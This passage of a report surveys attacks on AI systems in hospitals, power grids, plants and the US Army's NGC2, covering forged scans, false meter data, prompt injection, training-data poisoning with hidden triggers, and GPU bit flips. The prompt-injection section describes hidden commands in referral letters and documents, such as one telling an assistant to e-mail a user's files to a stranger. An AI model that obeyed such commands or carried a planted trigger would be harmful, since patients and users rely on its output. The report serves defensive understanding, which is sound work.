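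The warning helped with added tumours but hardly at all with removed ones, perhaps because a suspicious radiologist can examine an added tumour, while a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking lung. With only 15 readings, the true figure for added tumours could easily be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Warned radiologists also began to doubt real tumours.

This study measured *w*, the chance that a decision made during a compromise is wrong, for one kind of compromise. For altered scans, *w* was close to 1. Averaged over all of a hospital's scans, *w* would be far lower, because an attacker who wants to harm one patient alters only that patient's scan.

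Realistic forgery was essential to the attack. When the researchers had a program simply paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the same radiologists identified all ten as fakes, because the pasted lumps cut across airways and had the wrong texture. (He or she also called three of ten real scans fake.)

In a separate test, with a hospital's permission, the researchers hid a small computer on the cable between a CT scanner and the network, which took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and found that the images crossed the network unencrypted, so the hidden computer could read and change them. The company that supplied the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because this was "not common practice". The researchers showed that radiologists fail to spot altered scans and that an intruder could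 alter scans in a working hospital, but they did not test both together. The radiologists read scans from a research collection, and the network test did not use any patient's scan.

### What has changed since 2019

An attacker may no longer need to train a model to forge medical scans. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors that follow written instructions can now add lesions to real scans, or remove them, with high fidelity. The paper's collection of such forgeries covers 19 diseases.

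Two studies from 2026 tested radiologists on X-rays made by general-purpose image generators. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes one with 17 radiologists from six countries. Only 41% noticed the fakes without prompting. Once they knew that fakes were present, they correctly sorted real from fake 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Years of experience made no difference. Four AI models that could analyze images scored between 57% and 85% on the same X-rays.

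The other study tested something closer to tampering. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used AI to generate chest X-rays showing disease, sometimes from a written description alone and sometimes from a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, caught 45% of them overall, but only 30% of those that gpt-image-2 had made from a healthy X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 50 real X-rays a day would wrongly flag about four of them, and would probably soon stop reporting her suspicions.

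Software does not clearly solve the problem either. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) report in *HexMIL* that programs for detecting altered scans still struggle with forgeries from generators they were not trained on. Their own detector did better than its rivals on unfamiliar generators, but an attacker can choose a generator released after the detector was trained.

A digital signature avoids this contest, because if the scanner signs each image at the moment of capture, the signature will not match an altered image, however realistic the forgery. The standard file format for medical images already has room for a signature. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use one, and in 2026 the RSNA study still recommended it, which suggests that adoption has been slow. A signature helps only if the radiologist's viewing software checks it, and it does not protect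 against an intruder who controls the scanner's computer and alters the image before the scanner signs it.

### Sensors that agree and are wrong

A signature shows which device sent a reading, not whether the reading is true. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about networked robots and vehicles, where confirming a machine's identity doesn't show whether it is behaving properly. Someone who has taken over a genuine meter can send false readings with valid signatures, so engineers also compare readings with one another.

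Power companies cannot measure everything in a grid, and their meters are slightly inaccurate, so they routinely combine many readings into a best estimate of the grid's state. They then compare each reading with the value the estimate implies. If the differences are large, at least one meter is probably wrong.

The simplest case has two sensors that measure the same quantity, whose true value is 100. The estimate is their average.

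| Sensor A | Sensor B | Estimate | Distance of each sensor from the estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Passes |
| 100 | 120 | 110 | 10 | Raises an alarm |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | Passes |

In the last row the estimate is wrong by 20, twice as much as in the row above it, but the check passes because the sensors agree.

The same thing can happen in a whole grid. Suppose the readings are

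*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *x* is the true state of the grid, *H* describes what each meter should show for a given state, and *e* stands for small measurement errors. The company computes the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, and raises an alarm if the leftover differences, *z* − *Hx̂*, are too large. Now suppose an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, which is exactly the change that a real shift of *c* in the grid's state would have caused. The estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the leftover differences become

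(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

They are the same as before, so measurements that would have passed the check without the attack still pass with it, however large *c* is. An AI that used the estimate to decide which generators to run would then make decisions that suit the false estimate rather than the actual grid.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described this weakness in 2009. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014), a review of the work that followed, treats as proven that checks based on the differences between readings and their estimates are vulnerable. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) tested two detection methods that are effective against random errors, and both missed coordinated false readings. They rely on the assumption that bad readings will stand out from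 their estimates, which is reasonable for broken meters but wrong for an intelligent opponent.

The attack is difficult in practice. The attacker has to know *H*, which requires an accurate description of the grid, and has to control every meter that the imaginary shift would affect. A company can block many such attacks by protecting a well-chosen set of meters. The equation is also a simplification. Real grids run on alternating current, whose equations are not linear, so an attacker who relied on the simple version would leave some discrepancy. This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since the 2014 review also cites work on attacks against the more accurate equations.

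Adding a third sensor to the example helps, but perhaps less than expected. If two sensors falsely read 120 and the third correctly reads 100, the check raises an alarm, but an operator who then discards the outlier loses the only true reading. The third sensor's value depends on whether the attacker can reach it, which is why a guard that checks an AI needs sensors of its own.

### Text that a model treats as a command

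Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can treat text they are given to process as a command, a problem called prompt injection. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise referral letters and rank the patients by urgency, and one letter contains a sentence telling whoever processes it to rank this patient first. A clerk would find the sentence odd and ignore it, but the model might follow it. Unlike false meter readings, which give an AI the wrong facts for its proper task, an injected command can change the task itself.

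Ordinary software has a good defence against a similar attack. In a well-written database program, the programmer fixes the command in advance and the program sends the user's input separately, so the database treats that input as a value to look up, even if it looks like a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the referral letter as one run of text, and computes its answer from all of it.

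Developers can mark where the letter begins and train the model to ignore commands after that point. This makes the model less likely to obey them, but because it learned this behavior from examples, it may still obey a letter worded in a way the developers did not foresee. A strict ban on following instructions in documents would also defeat the purpose of many assistants. Someone who asks an assistant to handle the requests in her e-mail wants it to follow instructions that other people wrote. The assistant then has to judge which of them she would approve of, and it can be fooled, as a person can. Prompt injection therefore has no complete fix at present.

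Partial fixes can still be worth a lot, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a defence stops each attempt with probability *s*, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *s*^*n*

A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 through. If it stops 99.9%, the chance falls to just under 10%. Someone who sends the same letter 100 times may have a lower chance of success, because the model may respond the same way each time, while someone who learns from failed attempts may have a higher one. A hospital therefore can't judge its risk from the success rate per attempt unless it also knows how many letters a stranger can send before anybody notices.

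The harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead the people who read them, but the harm can spread much further if other software acts on the model's output. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other programs, in which a component meant for solving math problems could be made to run any code an attacker supplied. They also mention a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot that could leak data through the documents used to guide its answers. They conclude that owners should limit the automation in such systems. Both flaws were in real products, although their discovery does not show that anyone used them to do harm.

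### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt the examples developers use to train the program, long before the hospital buys it. The simplest method is to change labels, for instance by marking malignant tumours as benign, so that the model learns to make the same mistake. A more careful attacker plants a hidden trigger of the kind described earlier. In one experiment that Smith and Ingram cite, a classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. More recently, researchers have planted triggers by changing only the labels, not the pictures.

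Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, and people used to think that this quantity offered some protection, because earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the text. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch on text that included malicious documents. The smallest model had 600 million weights and learned from 6 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and the largest had 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens.

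The number of poisoned documents the attacker needed stayed nearly constant from the smallest model to the largest, so the poison that worked on the largest model was a far smaller share of its training text. If he had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the text, the largest model would have required about 43 times as much poison as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task.

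A likely explanation is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. Adding ordinary text lowers the proportion of poisoned documents but does not counteract their effect. If this is right, collecting more data does not protect against poisoning, and developers have to find the poisoned documents or test for their effects.

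The study does not show that poisoning a leading commercial model is easy. The largest models in use have far more than 13 billion weights, and the pattern may or may not hold at that size. The researchers also put the malicious documents directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish them where developers collect text, get them past any filters, and hope that later training did not weaken the effect. The study tested language models, whereas a tumour detector learns from labelled scans, often only hundreds or thousands of them, and the number of bad scans needed to corrupt it could be quite different. But in so small a collection, one dishonest or careless person who labels scans has a great deal of influence.

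### A single bit in the model's memory

Even a model trained on clean data can change while it is running. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the model's weights sit in the GPU's memory as rows of tiny electric charges. A program that reads some rows often enough can make charge leak from neighboring rows, until a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Engineers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computers for more than a decade, but *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card.

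Changing a single bit can greatly change a model's weight because of how computers store numbers. Many models keep each weight in 16 bits, some of which set the number's size in powers of two. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the effect of the weights around it. Changing a bit that holds the number's finer digits has little effect.

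The researchers confirmed this by attacking five image-recognition models on an NVIDIA A6000, a common workstation card. One flip of the highest size bit cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The most accurate model fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the finer digits had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were usually enough. The attack would leave the file from which the owner loaded the model intact, so the owner would have to check the copy in memory to detect the change.

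The attack worked only if the attacker could run his own programs on the same card as the victim, as can happen when a cloud company rents one card to several customers in turn. The card's error-correcting code also had to be off. The researchers found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, but could not say exactly why.

NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence, and at the time it looked like a good one. The card stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the damaged pattern is still closest to the original, and the card repairs it. If two flip, the pattern is halfway between valid ones, so the card can detect the error but not correct it. On the A6000, this protection slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

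But if three bits flip, the damaged pattern can lie one step from a different valid pattern. The card then "repairs" it to the wrong value and reports no uncorrectable error. This seemed unlikely to matter when flips were rare, but a year later some of the same researchers made them common. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With error correction on, the researchers caused an uncorrectable double error about once an hour, and each one put the card out of use until somebody reset it. They also caused triple errors that went undetected, and showed that an attacker could take control of the whole machine. An attacker with that control can alter a model directly, without Rowhammer.

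Error correction is still worth having because it repairs most bit flips and turns most of the rest into crashes, which operators can see. A crash is better than a silent error in a tumour detector, because a radiologist can read scans without it for 20 minutes, but crashes are a more serious problem for a machine that has to keep running. Not sharing hardware with strangers is a stronger defence. A hospital that runs its detector on its own card, with nobody else's programs on it, is much harder to attack this way.

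### Faulty chips without an attacker

A computer can also produce wrong results by itself. Some processors have a defect that occasionally makes a calculation come out wrong, with no crash or error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption, the term *GPUThor* also uses for the undetected triple errors.

From inside the model, a weight changed by an attacker looks the same as one changed by a defect, but attacks and defects differ in which weights they change and when. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a one-in-16 chance of hitting the highest size bit. *GPUHammer* cites earlier simulations in which nearly half of a model's weights were vulnerable to a flip there, so perhaps one random flip in 30 would do serious damage. An attacker can keep trying until one does. A defect doesn't target particular patients, so its effects will tend to show up in ordinary tests if someone runs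 them on the faulty machine, but the manufacturer's tests on a healthy machine would miss it.

Error-correcting memory protects numbers in storage, so it does not help much against a defective calculation. If the processor adds two numbers wrongly, the memory preserves the wrong sum. For an important decision, an owner can run the same calculation on two separate machines and compare the answers. The owner can also run a few stored scans through the detector every morning and compare the results with those it gave when new. This would catch a model that a flipped bit had reduced to guessing, whatever flipped it, but not a trigger that none of the stored scans contained.

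### Changing the answer

An intruder can also falsify the AI's output. If a detector sends "no tumour found" across the same unencrypted network that carried the scan, replacing that message requires no knowledge of machine learning. Smith and Ingram argue more generally that, for someone who already has access to an AI system, breaking into the parts around the model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that researchers prefer to study, some of which may fail outside the laboratory.

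Forging a scan is harder than changing the AI detector's answer, but it deceives the radiologist as well as the detector, and their matching conclusions seem to confirm each other. If an intruder changes only the answer, the true scan remains in the archive, and a radiologist who reads it carefully may find the tumour. In a plant where the AI's output goes straight to a pump or valve, nobody reads the original data before the machine moves, so changing the command is simpler than forging the data and works just as well.

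### Which attacks need the least access?

The table starts with the routes that need the least access. The order is approximate, because access that is hard for a stranger to get may be easy for an employee.

| Route | What the attacker needs | How visible the change is | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in text | A way to put a document in front of the model | Anyone who reads the document may notice it | Flaws found in real products |
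| Malicious model or software package | An account on a public sharing site | Security tools can find some of them | In use |
| Poisoned training data | A way to publish or label data that developers collect | Very hard to see until the trigger appears | Laboratory |
| Bit flips in memory | Permission to run programs on the same card | Large errors or crashes, but some changes are silent | Laboratory |
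| Altered scan | A place on the hospital's network | Radiologists usually miss it | Laboratory, and a hospital test with a dummy |
| Altered command or controller | A place on the network, or an exposed controller | Obvious if the service stops | In use against waterworks |
| Coordinated false readings | Control of several meters and knowledge of the grid | Passes the usual check | Calculation and simulation |

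The attacks already in use are the cruder ones. The false PyTorch package stole files from developers' computers, and the intruders in Minnesota locked operators out of their controllers, neither of which required misleading an AI. An owner with little money should first control what software comes in and take controllers off the Internet. These measures also make some of the subtler attacks harder, since an intruder who cannot get onto the network cannot alter a scan there.

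Subtle attacks may happen without being reported. People notice when an attack stops a service, but a well-forged scan leads to what looks like an ordinary diagnosis, so reported cases would favour crude attacks even if both kinds were common. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a hypothetical breach in which somebody slips 47 synthetic images into a hospital's archive. One of them leads to a needless biopsy, and the hospital learns of the forgeries only from a security review weeks later. A real hospital that neither digitally signs its scans nor keeps a separate copy would struggle to show that this had never happened there.

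## Confidentiality and privacy: what AI reveals when it is given wide access

An intruder who only copies data does not disturb the AI's decisions, so any harm comes later, from what the intruder does with the data. AI increases the potential harm because it usually works better with more data, so its owners bring together information that used to be kept separately. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who is responsible for the US Army's networks, described such a plan in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He said the Army's data was "siloed in all these different places", and that the Army would gather it in one protected place and then use AI on it.

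Whether pooling records makes breaches worse on average depends on how many ways there are into the pool. Suppose a health service has 20 clinics, each with the records of 50,000 patients. In any year an intruder has a 2% chance of getting into a given clinic's database, independently of the others. The service could leave the databases separate or pool them so that an AI can search all million records. The pool might have one way in, or 20, one through each clinic's software, each with the same 2% chance of a break-in.

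| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Records exposed by a breach | Average exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate databases | 33% | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| One pool, one way in | 2% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| One pool, 20 ways in | 33% | 1,000,000 | 332,000 |

With one way in, pooling leaves the average unchanged but replaces fairly frequent small breaches with a rare enormous one. Pooling might even be an improvement, since the service could afford to guard one database better than 20. With 20 ways in, the average is about 17 times higher. The service can bring it back down to 20,000 by letting each clinic's software reach only that clinic's patients, but then the AI can search only one clinic's records, which removes much of the reason for pooling them.

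Counting records also understates the harm, because data can reveal more when combined. One list may hold a patient's address, another her appointments and a third her prescriptions. A burglar with all three could work out when she will be out and which drugs she keeps at home.

An AI supplier that keeps its own copy of the data creates another place where it can be exposed. In May 2025 Serviceaide, an American company that sells AI software for help desks, disclosed that a database of patients of Catholic Health, a hospital group in western New York, had been open to the Internet for about seven weeks the previous autumn. The company told the US health department that the exposure affected 483,126 people. It had found no evidence that anyone copied the records but could not rule it out. The exposure came from an ordinary database mistake, not from a model's output. Even without it there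 would have been a privacy problem, because most of those patients had probably never heard of Serviceaide, and they had little say in whether it held their records.

### From stolen data to a burst tank

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice for owners of operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that centralizing a plant's data for an AI is itself a risk, because attackers who obtain the data can target their damage more precisely.

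In a hypothetical example, an AI keeps the pressure in a tank at 6 bar by adjusting a pump. The tank may burst above 9 bar. An alarm sounds if the pressure reading goes below 5 bar or above 7, or changes by more than 0.3 bar in a minute. An attacker has found a way to alter the reading. If he subtracts 4 bar from it, the reading falls to 2 and the alarm sounds at once.

Now suppose he has also stolen the alarm limits from the pool of data that the owner assembled for the AI. He subtracts 0.2 bar in the first minute, and the reading falls to 5.8, which is within the limits. The AI raises the real pressure until the reading is back at 6. He then subtracts another 0.2 bar, and so on. If *p* is the real pressure and *b* is the total he has subtracted, the reading is *p* − *b*. The AI holds the reading at 6, so

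*p* = 6 + *b*

| Minutes since the start | Subtracted from the reading | Reading after the AI's correction | Real pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 bar | 6 bar |
| 5 | 1 bar | 6 bar | 7 bar |
| 10 | 2 bar | 6 bar | 8 bar |
| 15 | 3 bar | 6 bar | 9 bar |
| 20 | 4 bar | 6 bar | 10 bar |

After 15 minutes the tank is at its limit, and no alarm has sounded.

The theft alone would have had no physical effect, since the attacker also had to be able to change the reading. Without the alarm limits, he could have guessed that 0.02 bar a minute was slow enough to avoid an alarm, but he would then have needed two and a half hours, during which an operator might have noticed how hard the pump was working. The stolen limits made the attack faster and more certain. A mechanical relief valve would have stopped it with or without them, because the valve responds to the actual pressure and not to the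 reading. Kamacite, the group that spent months mapping control loops in American infrastructure, was presumably looking for this kind of information.

CISA and its partners single out engineering data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents, as having lasting value to attackers because much of what it describes is slow to change. An owner who discovers the theft can change the alarm limits in an afternoon, but moving the pipes would take much longer.

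A model trained on measurements may reveal sensitive information even after the individual readings are out of date. For example, if the owner trains a model on a year of readings of the water flow into a military base to predict the flow at any hour, the model has to retain the base's routine in some form, even if the owner later deletes the readings. Someone who steals the model, or is merely allowed to request predictions from it, might learn when the base is busy and notice when its routine changes. The agencies say only that measurements *may* persist in this way, and how much anyone could recover would depend on the model.

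They advise owners not to share sensitive data with models hosted by outsiders, and to settle in the contract whether a supplier may train on it. They also recommend pushing data out of the plant's network to the AI, so the AI needs no standing access to the plant. This protects well against an intruder who breaks into the AI to reach the pumps. It protects confidentiality much less, because the copy outside the plant is still worth stealing.

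### Readers with different clearances

Armed forces have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They label documents unclassified, secret or top secret, and clear each person to read up to one of these levels. The simplest way to keep the levels apart is to give each its own computers and network. But then an officer may need three screens on her desk, and no program can combine the information on them.

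Multilevel security uses two rules to let people with different clearances share one system. Nobody may read anything above their clearance, and a program that has read a document may not write to any place with a lower security label. Without the second rule, a faulty or malicious program run by someone entitled to read a secret could copy it into a public file without that person noticing.

Neumann, in his 2022 column in Communications of the ACM, called this one of the most demanding areas of trustworthy computing. Most projects in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that a software kernel, the core of the operating system, could enforce the separation. Neumann thought the hardware was inadequate then and still was in 2022. A kernel relies on the processor and memory to keep one program out of another's data, so it can't make up for hardware that doesn't. The exceptions he named built some of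 the separation into the hardware, and included a modification of Multics in the early 1970s and PSOS, a design from his own institute.

AI assistants make the second rule much harder to work with. Suppose an officer asks an assistant which road a supply convoy should take tomorrow. The assistant reads a public road map, the convoy's secret schedule, and an informer's top-secret report that the enemy has mined the bridge on the southern road. It answers, "the northern road."

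Nothing in those words looks secret, and the northern road is on the public map. But a driver who knows that the southern road is shorter will wonder why he isn't taking it. If the enemy starts wondering too, the informer may be in danger. The label therefore has to depend on what the assistant read. With the levels numbered 0 for public, 1 for secret and 2 for top secret, the rule is

label of answer = max(0, 1, 2) = 2

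so the answer is top secret, and the driver may not see it.

A lower label would be justified if someone could show that the informer's report had not influenced the answer. Reading the answer can't show this, and neither can asking the assistant, whose explanation may also be unreliable. But the system could run the question again without the report. Suppose the second answer is also "the northern road", perhaps because the southern road is narrow. The system can then release the second answer as merely secret, because the report played no part in producing it.

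But it would have to release the second answer, computed without the report, even when the two differed. If it gave no answer whenever they differed, the driver could infer that there was a top-secret reason to go another way. He can safely receive only the second answer, so there is no point in showing the report to the assistant on his behalf.

### What the labels cost

The highest-label rule quickly makes most answers unusable for most people. Suppose that one document in 50 is top secret and that an assistant reads 20 documents, picked independently, for each question. The chance that at least one is top secret is

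1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

so a third of the answers are top secret, although 98% of the documents are not. An assistant that reads 100 documents per question produces top-secret answers 87% of the time. If it also remembers earlier conversations, nearly everything it writes will carry the top label before long. A human reviewer could lower the label on harmless answers, but she would have to work out what each one gives away, and she would be doing it all day.

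The usual remedy is to limit the search to documents the user is allowed to read. The database checks the user's permissions before it releases any document to the assistant, so a driver with a secret clearance gets an answer based only on public and secret documents. The check has to be in the database because an assistant that has already read the informer's report may reveal it by accident or be persuaded to reveal it, even if it was told not to.

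This solves most of the labelling problem, on several conditions. The documents must be labelled correctly, and people who have changed jobs must have lost their old permissions. Developers must not have trained the model on documents above the user's clearance, because the database can't withhold what is already in the weights. The assistant must not carry anything over from a general's conversation to a driver's. The system must also limit where the assistant can send information. If a document the general is entitled to read contains a hidden command to e-mail her files to a stranger, a permission check on reading will not stop the e-mail.

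Documents that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. A hundred unclassified orders for fuel, tyres and bandages may reveal the date of an offensive. A clerk with access to all of them would probably never read them all, but an AI assistant can do so in seconds and infer the date for anyone who asks. A rule that gives the answer the highest classification among its sources would wrongly label it "unclassified".

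In the convoy example, the system has worked as designed, yet the driver may be sent over a mined bridge. A person who has read the informer's report can order the convoy north and give a cover story, such as roadworks. Deciding how much to reveal to save a life requires weighing the consequences, which these checks do not do. An organisation that relies on permission checks still needs someone who sees everything and has time to think about who should be told.

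### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

The US Army is trying to pool its data and control access to it on a very large scale. Its Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, replaces separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with shared data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: the radios and satellite links that move data, the computers that store it, a common data layer that uses AI to help supply it, and the applications that soldiers use. In July 2025 the Army chose Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype with partners including the data company Palantir.

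On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a US Army chief technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype of NGC2, a battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir, called it "very high risk" in a memo. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025) quotes the memo's central complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities waiting for assessment. *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau) reports that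 Chiulli thought there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

A system in which every user can reach everything has the same weakness as the pool with 20 ways in, but here every user is a way in. The missing logs made this worse, because a stolen file can be copied without being removed, and a record of who opened it may be the only sign of the theft. Chiulli's main fear was that an enemy could gain lasting access without being detected.

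Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. That may be true, but the complaint was about the system as a whole. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone in early October that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, and that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities.

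Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, was more specific. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) quotes him as saying that the company had "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had", referring to Anduril's software, and that the initial prototype had not included them. He also said the leak was in bad faith. His account is compatible with the memo. The protections were off when Chiulli looked and on a month later, and prototypes often begin without them. It is still unclear how well the protections work, and the public assurances on that point came from the people responsible for the system.

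Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the form of the complaint. He said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should raise such concerns in conversation. Conversation is faster, but it leaves no record for the next official to check. Without the memo, the public would not have learned that the controls were missing.

The Army has a serious reason to hurry. A commander who gets the right information too late can lose soldiers even without a security breach. Anduril says that in a live-fire exercise that September, gun crews using its software fired within seconds, while crews on the old system struggled with delays. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argues in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the biggest risk to national defence is failing to move fast enough.

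Congress was less sure, and in December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported moves there to withhold half of the programme's money. The programme still went ahead, and in June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, again with Palantir (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). At the end of July, after a large exercise in the Mojave Desert, the Army declared the system ready to spread to more units.

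By then NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials said that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the system, and is still scanned afterwards. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. If these accounts are right, the Army has done much to address the complaint about unassessed software.

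Scanning an application for flaws does not show who can see what with it, such as whether a private can open a general's files. Soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders had the suppliers redesign the tablets to need only one login, with further checks in the background. Soldiers won't try to get round a login they can manage, but if the enemy picks up a tablet that is already logged in, only the background checks protect the data. *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) quotes an officer of the division testing the system, who said in November 2026 that its shared data layer was "accessible from all Echelons". That could mean that every level of command can reach the data it needs, or that every level can reach all of it.

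The Army could test the system's access controls by giving testers accounts with low clearances, having them ask for top-secret documents both directly and through an AI assistant, and checking whether the logs recorded each attempt. Neither its July announcement nor the Axios report gives the result of such a test. GAO examined the programme's schedule and costs in August 2026 and noted that later tests would review the system's vulnerabilities. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the first corps to replace its old network is getting only the communications and computing layers for now. I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, was to get all four layers, starting with software in October 2026.

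## Survivability: what happens when the network, the power or the cloud fails

An army division that keeps its maps, orders and supply lists on one shared network has to plan for network failures. An intruder, a flooded cable duct or a bad software update could bring the network down, and the soldiers would still need to know where the ammunition is. Whether they can find out depends on the system's survivability, which is its ability to keep essential services going and to recover.

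Survivability is easy to confuse with reliability, fault tolerance and security. A hospital's blood-testing machine is reliable if it breaks down only once in five years. It is fault-tolerant if it has two power supplies and keeps running when one burns out, and secure if strangers cannot get into its computer. But if a burst pipe flooded the laboratory, the hospital would have no blood tests even if its machine had all three qualities. A hospital with an older machine and an agreement with a laboratory across town could still get its blood tests done.

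*Practical Architectures for Survivable Systems and Networks* (Neumann, 2000), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, argued that any definition of survivability has to name the adverse conditions the system should withstand. For example, a hospital that says it can survive a power cut should state whether it means a cut of two hours or two weeks.

Neumann treated security, reliability and adequate performance as parts of survivability because they are hard to separate in practice. A doctor who cannot open a test result has the same availability problem whether the cause is an attacker, a broken disk or an overloaded server. If three teams work on these causes separately, each may do its own job well but leave gaps between them. Neumann called survivability a "weak-link" problem because a failure in any one of these areas can defeat it.

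Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute worked on the same problem in the late 1990s. For them, a survivable system also has to fulfil its mission in time, so a correct blood result that arrives after the operation is a failure. *Survivable Network Analysis Method* (Mead, Ellison and colleagues, 2000) assesses a system's ability to resist attacks, recognise those that get through, and recover from them. It includes recognition and recovery because survivability work assumes that resistance, the usual focus of security work, will sometimes fail.

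### When stopping is dangerous

Designers have to choose in advance what a pump, door or car will do if its controller fails. A fail-safe design stops in a harmless state, as when a lift that starts to fall clamps itself to its rails. A fail-operational design keeps working, perhaps less well, and is used where stopping would do harm.

Neumann's 2022 column in Communications of the ACM mentions two other requirements for systems that must respond in real time. A fail-soft system gives up some functions to keep others, and a fail-secure one keeps intruders out even when it breaks. These aims can conflict. For example, in a power cut, the electric lock on a hospital ward's fire exit should open, but the lock on its drug storeroom should stay shut.

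A ventilator that breathes for an unconscious patient has to be fail-operational, since the patient may die within minutes if it stops. Hospital ventilators therefore have a battery and an alarm, and a nurse can take over with a hand-squeezed bag. Each patient ventilated this way needs their own nurse, so on a ward with ten ventilators and three nurses, only three patients could be kept breathing by hand if all ten machines failed.

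If an AI adjusts a ventilator, the designers have to decide what the machine does when the AI stops responding. Keeping the last setting is probably right for a few minutes, but it becomes wrong if the patient's lungs get worse. Designers of chemical plants and pumping stations face the same problem over longer periods.

A shutdown that hurts nobody may still be a failure of survivability. Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster than it can be replaced* (2026) describes a ransomware attack that leaves a chemical plant in a safe state, but the operators cannot restart it for weeks. Shankar Somasundaram, whose company Asimily tracks connected devices in factories, says he has seen plants restore a controller from a backup after the engineer who understood its settings had left, when nobody could confirm that the settings were still correct. Some recoveries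 took a few days longer than planned, and others took months longer. A long shutdown at a paint plant costs the owner money, but one at a plant that makes the chlorine for a region's drinking water can endanger the people who drink it.

### Forty-four hours a year

An AI that runs in the cloud is available only while everything between it and its user is working. Suppose that a hospital's AI needs electricity, the hospital network, an Internet connection, a cloud company's computers and the AI supplier's own software. Each is available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. The AI is then available for

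0.999^5 = 99.5%

of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so each service alone is down for about 9 hours a year, but the chain is down for about 44.

Now suppose the hospital has a fallback, such as radiologists who can read scans without the AI, and it covers 95% of the outage time. Patients then go without scan readings for only about 2 hours a year, so a decent fallback can help them more than a large improvement in any one of the five services.

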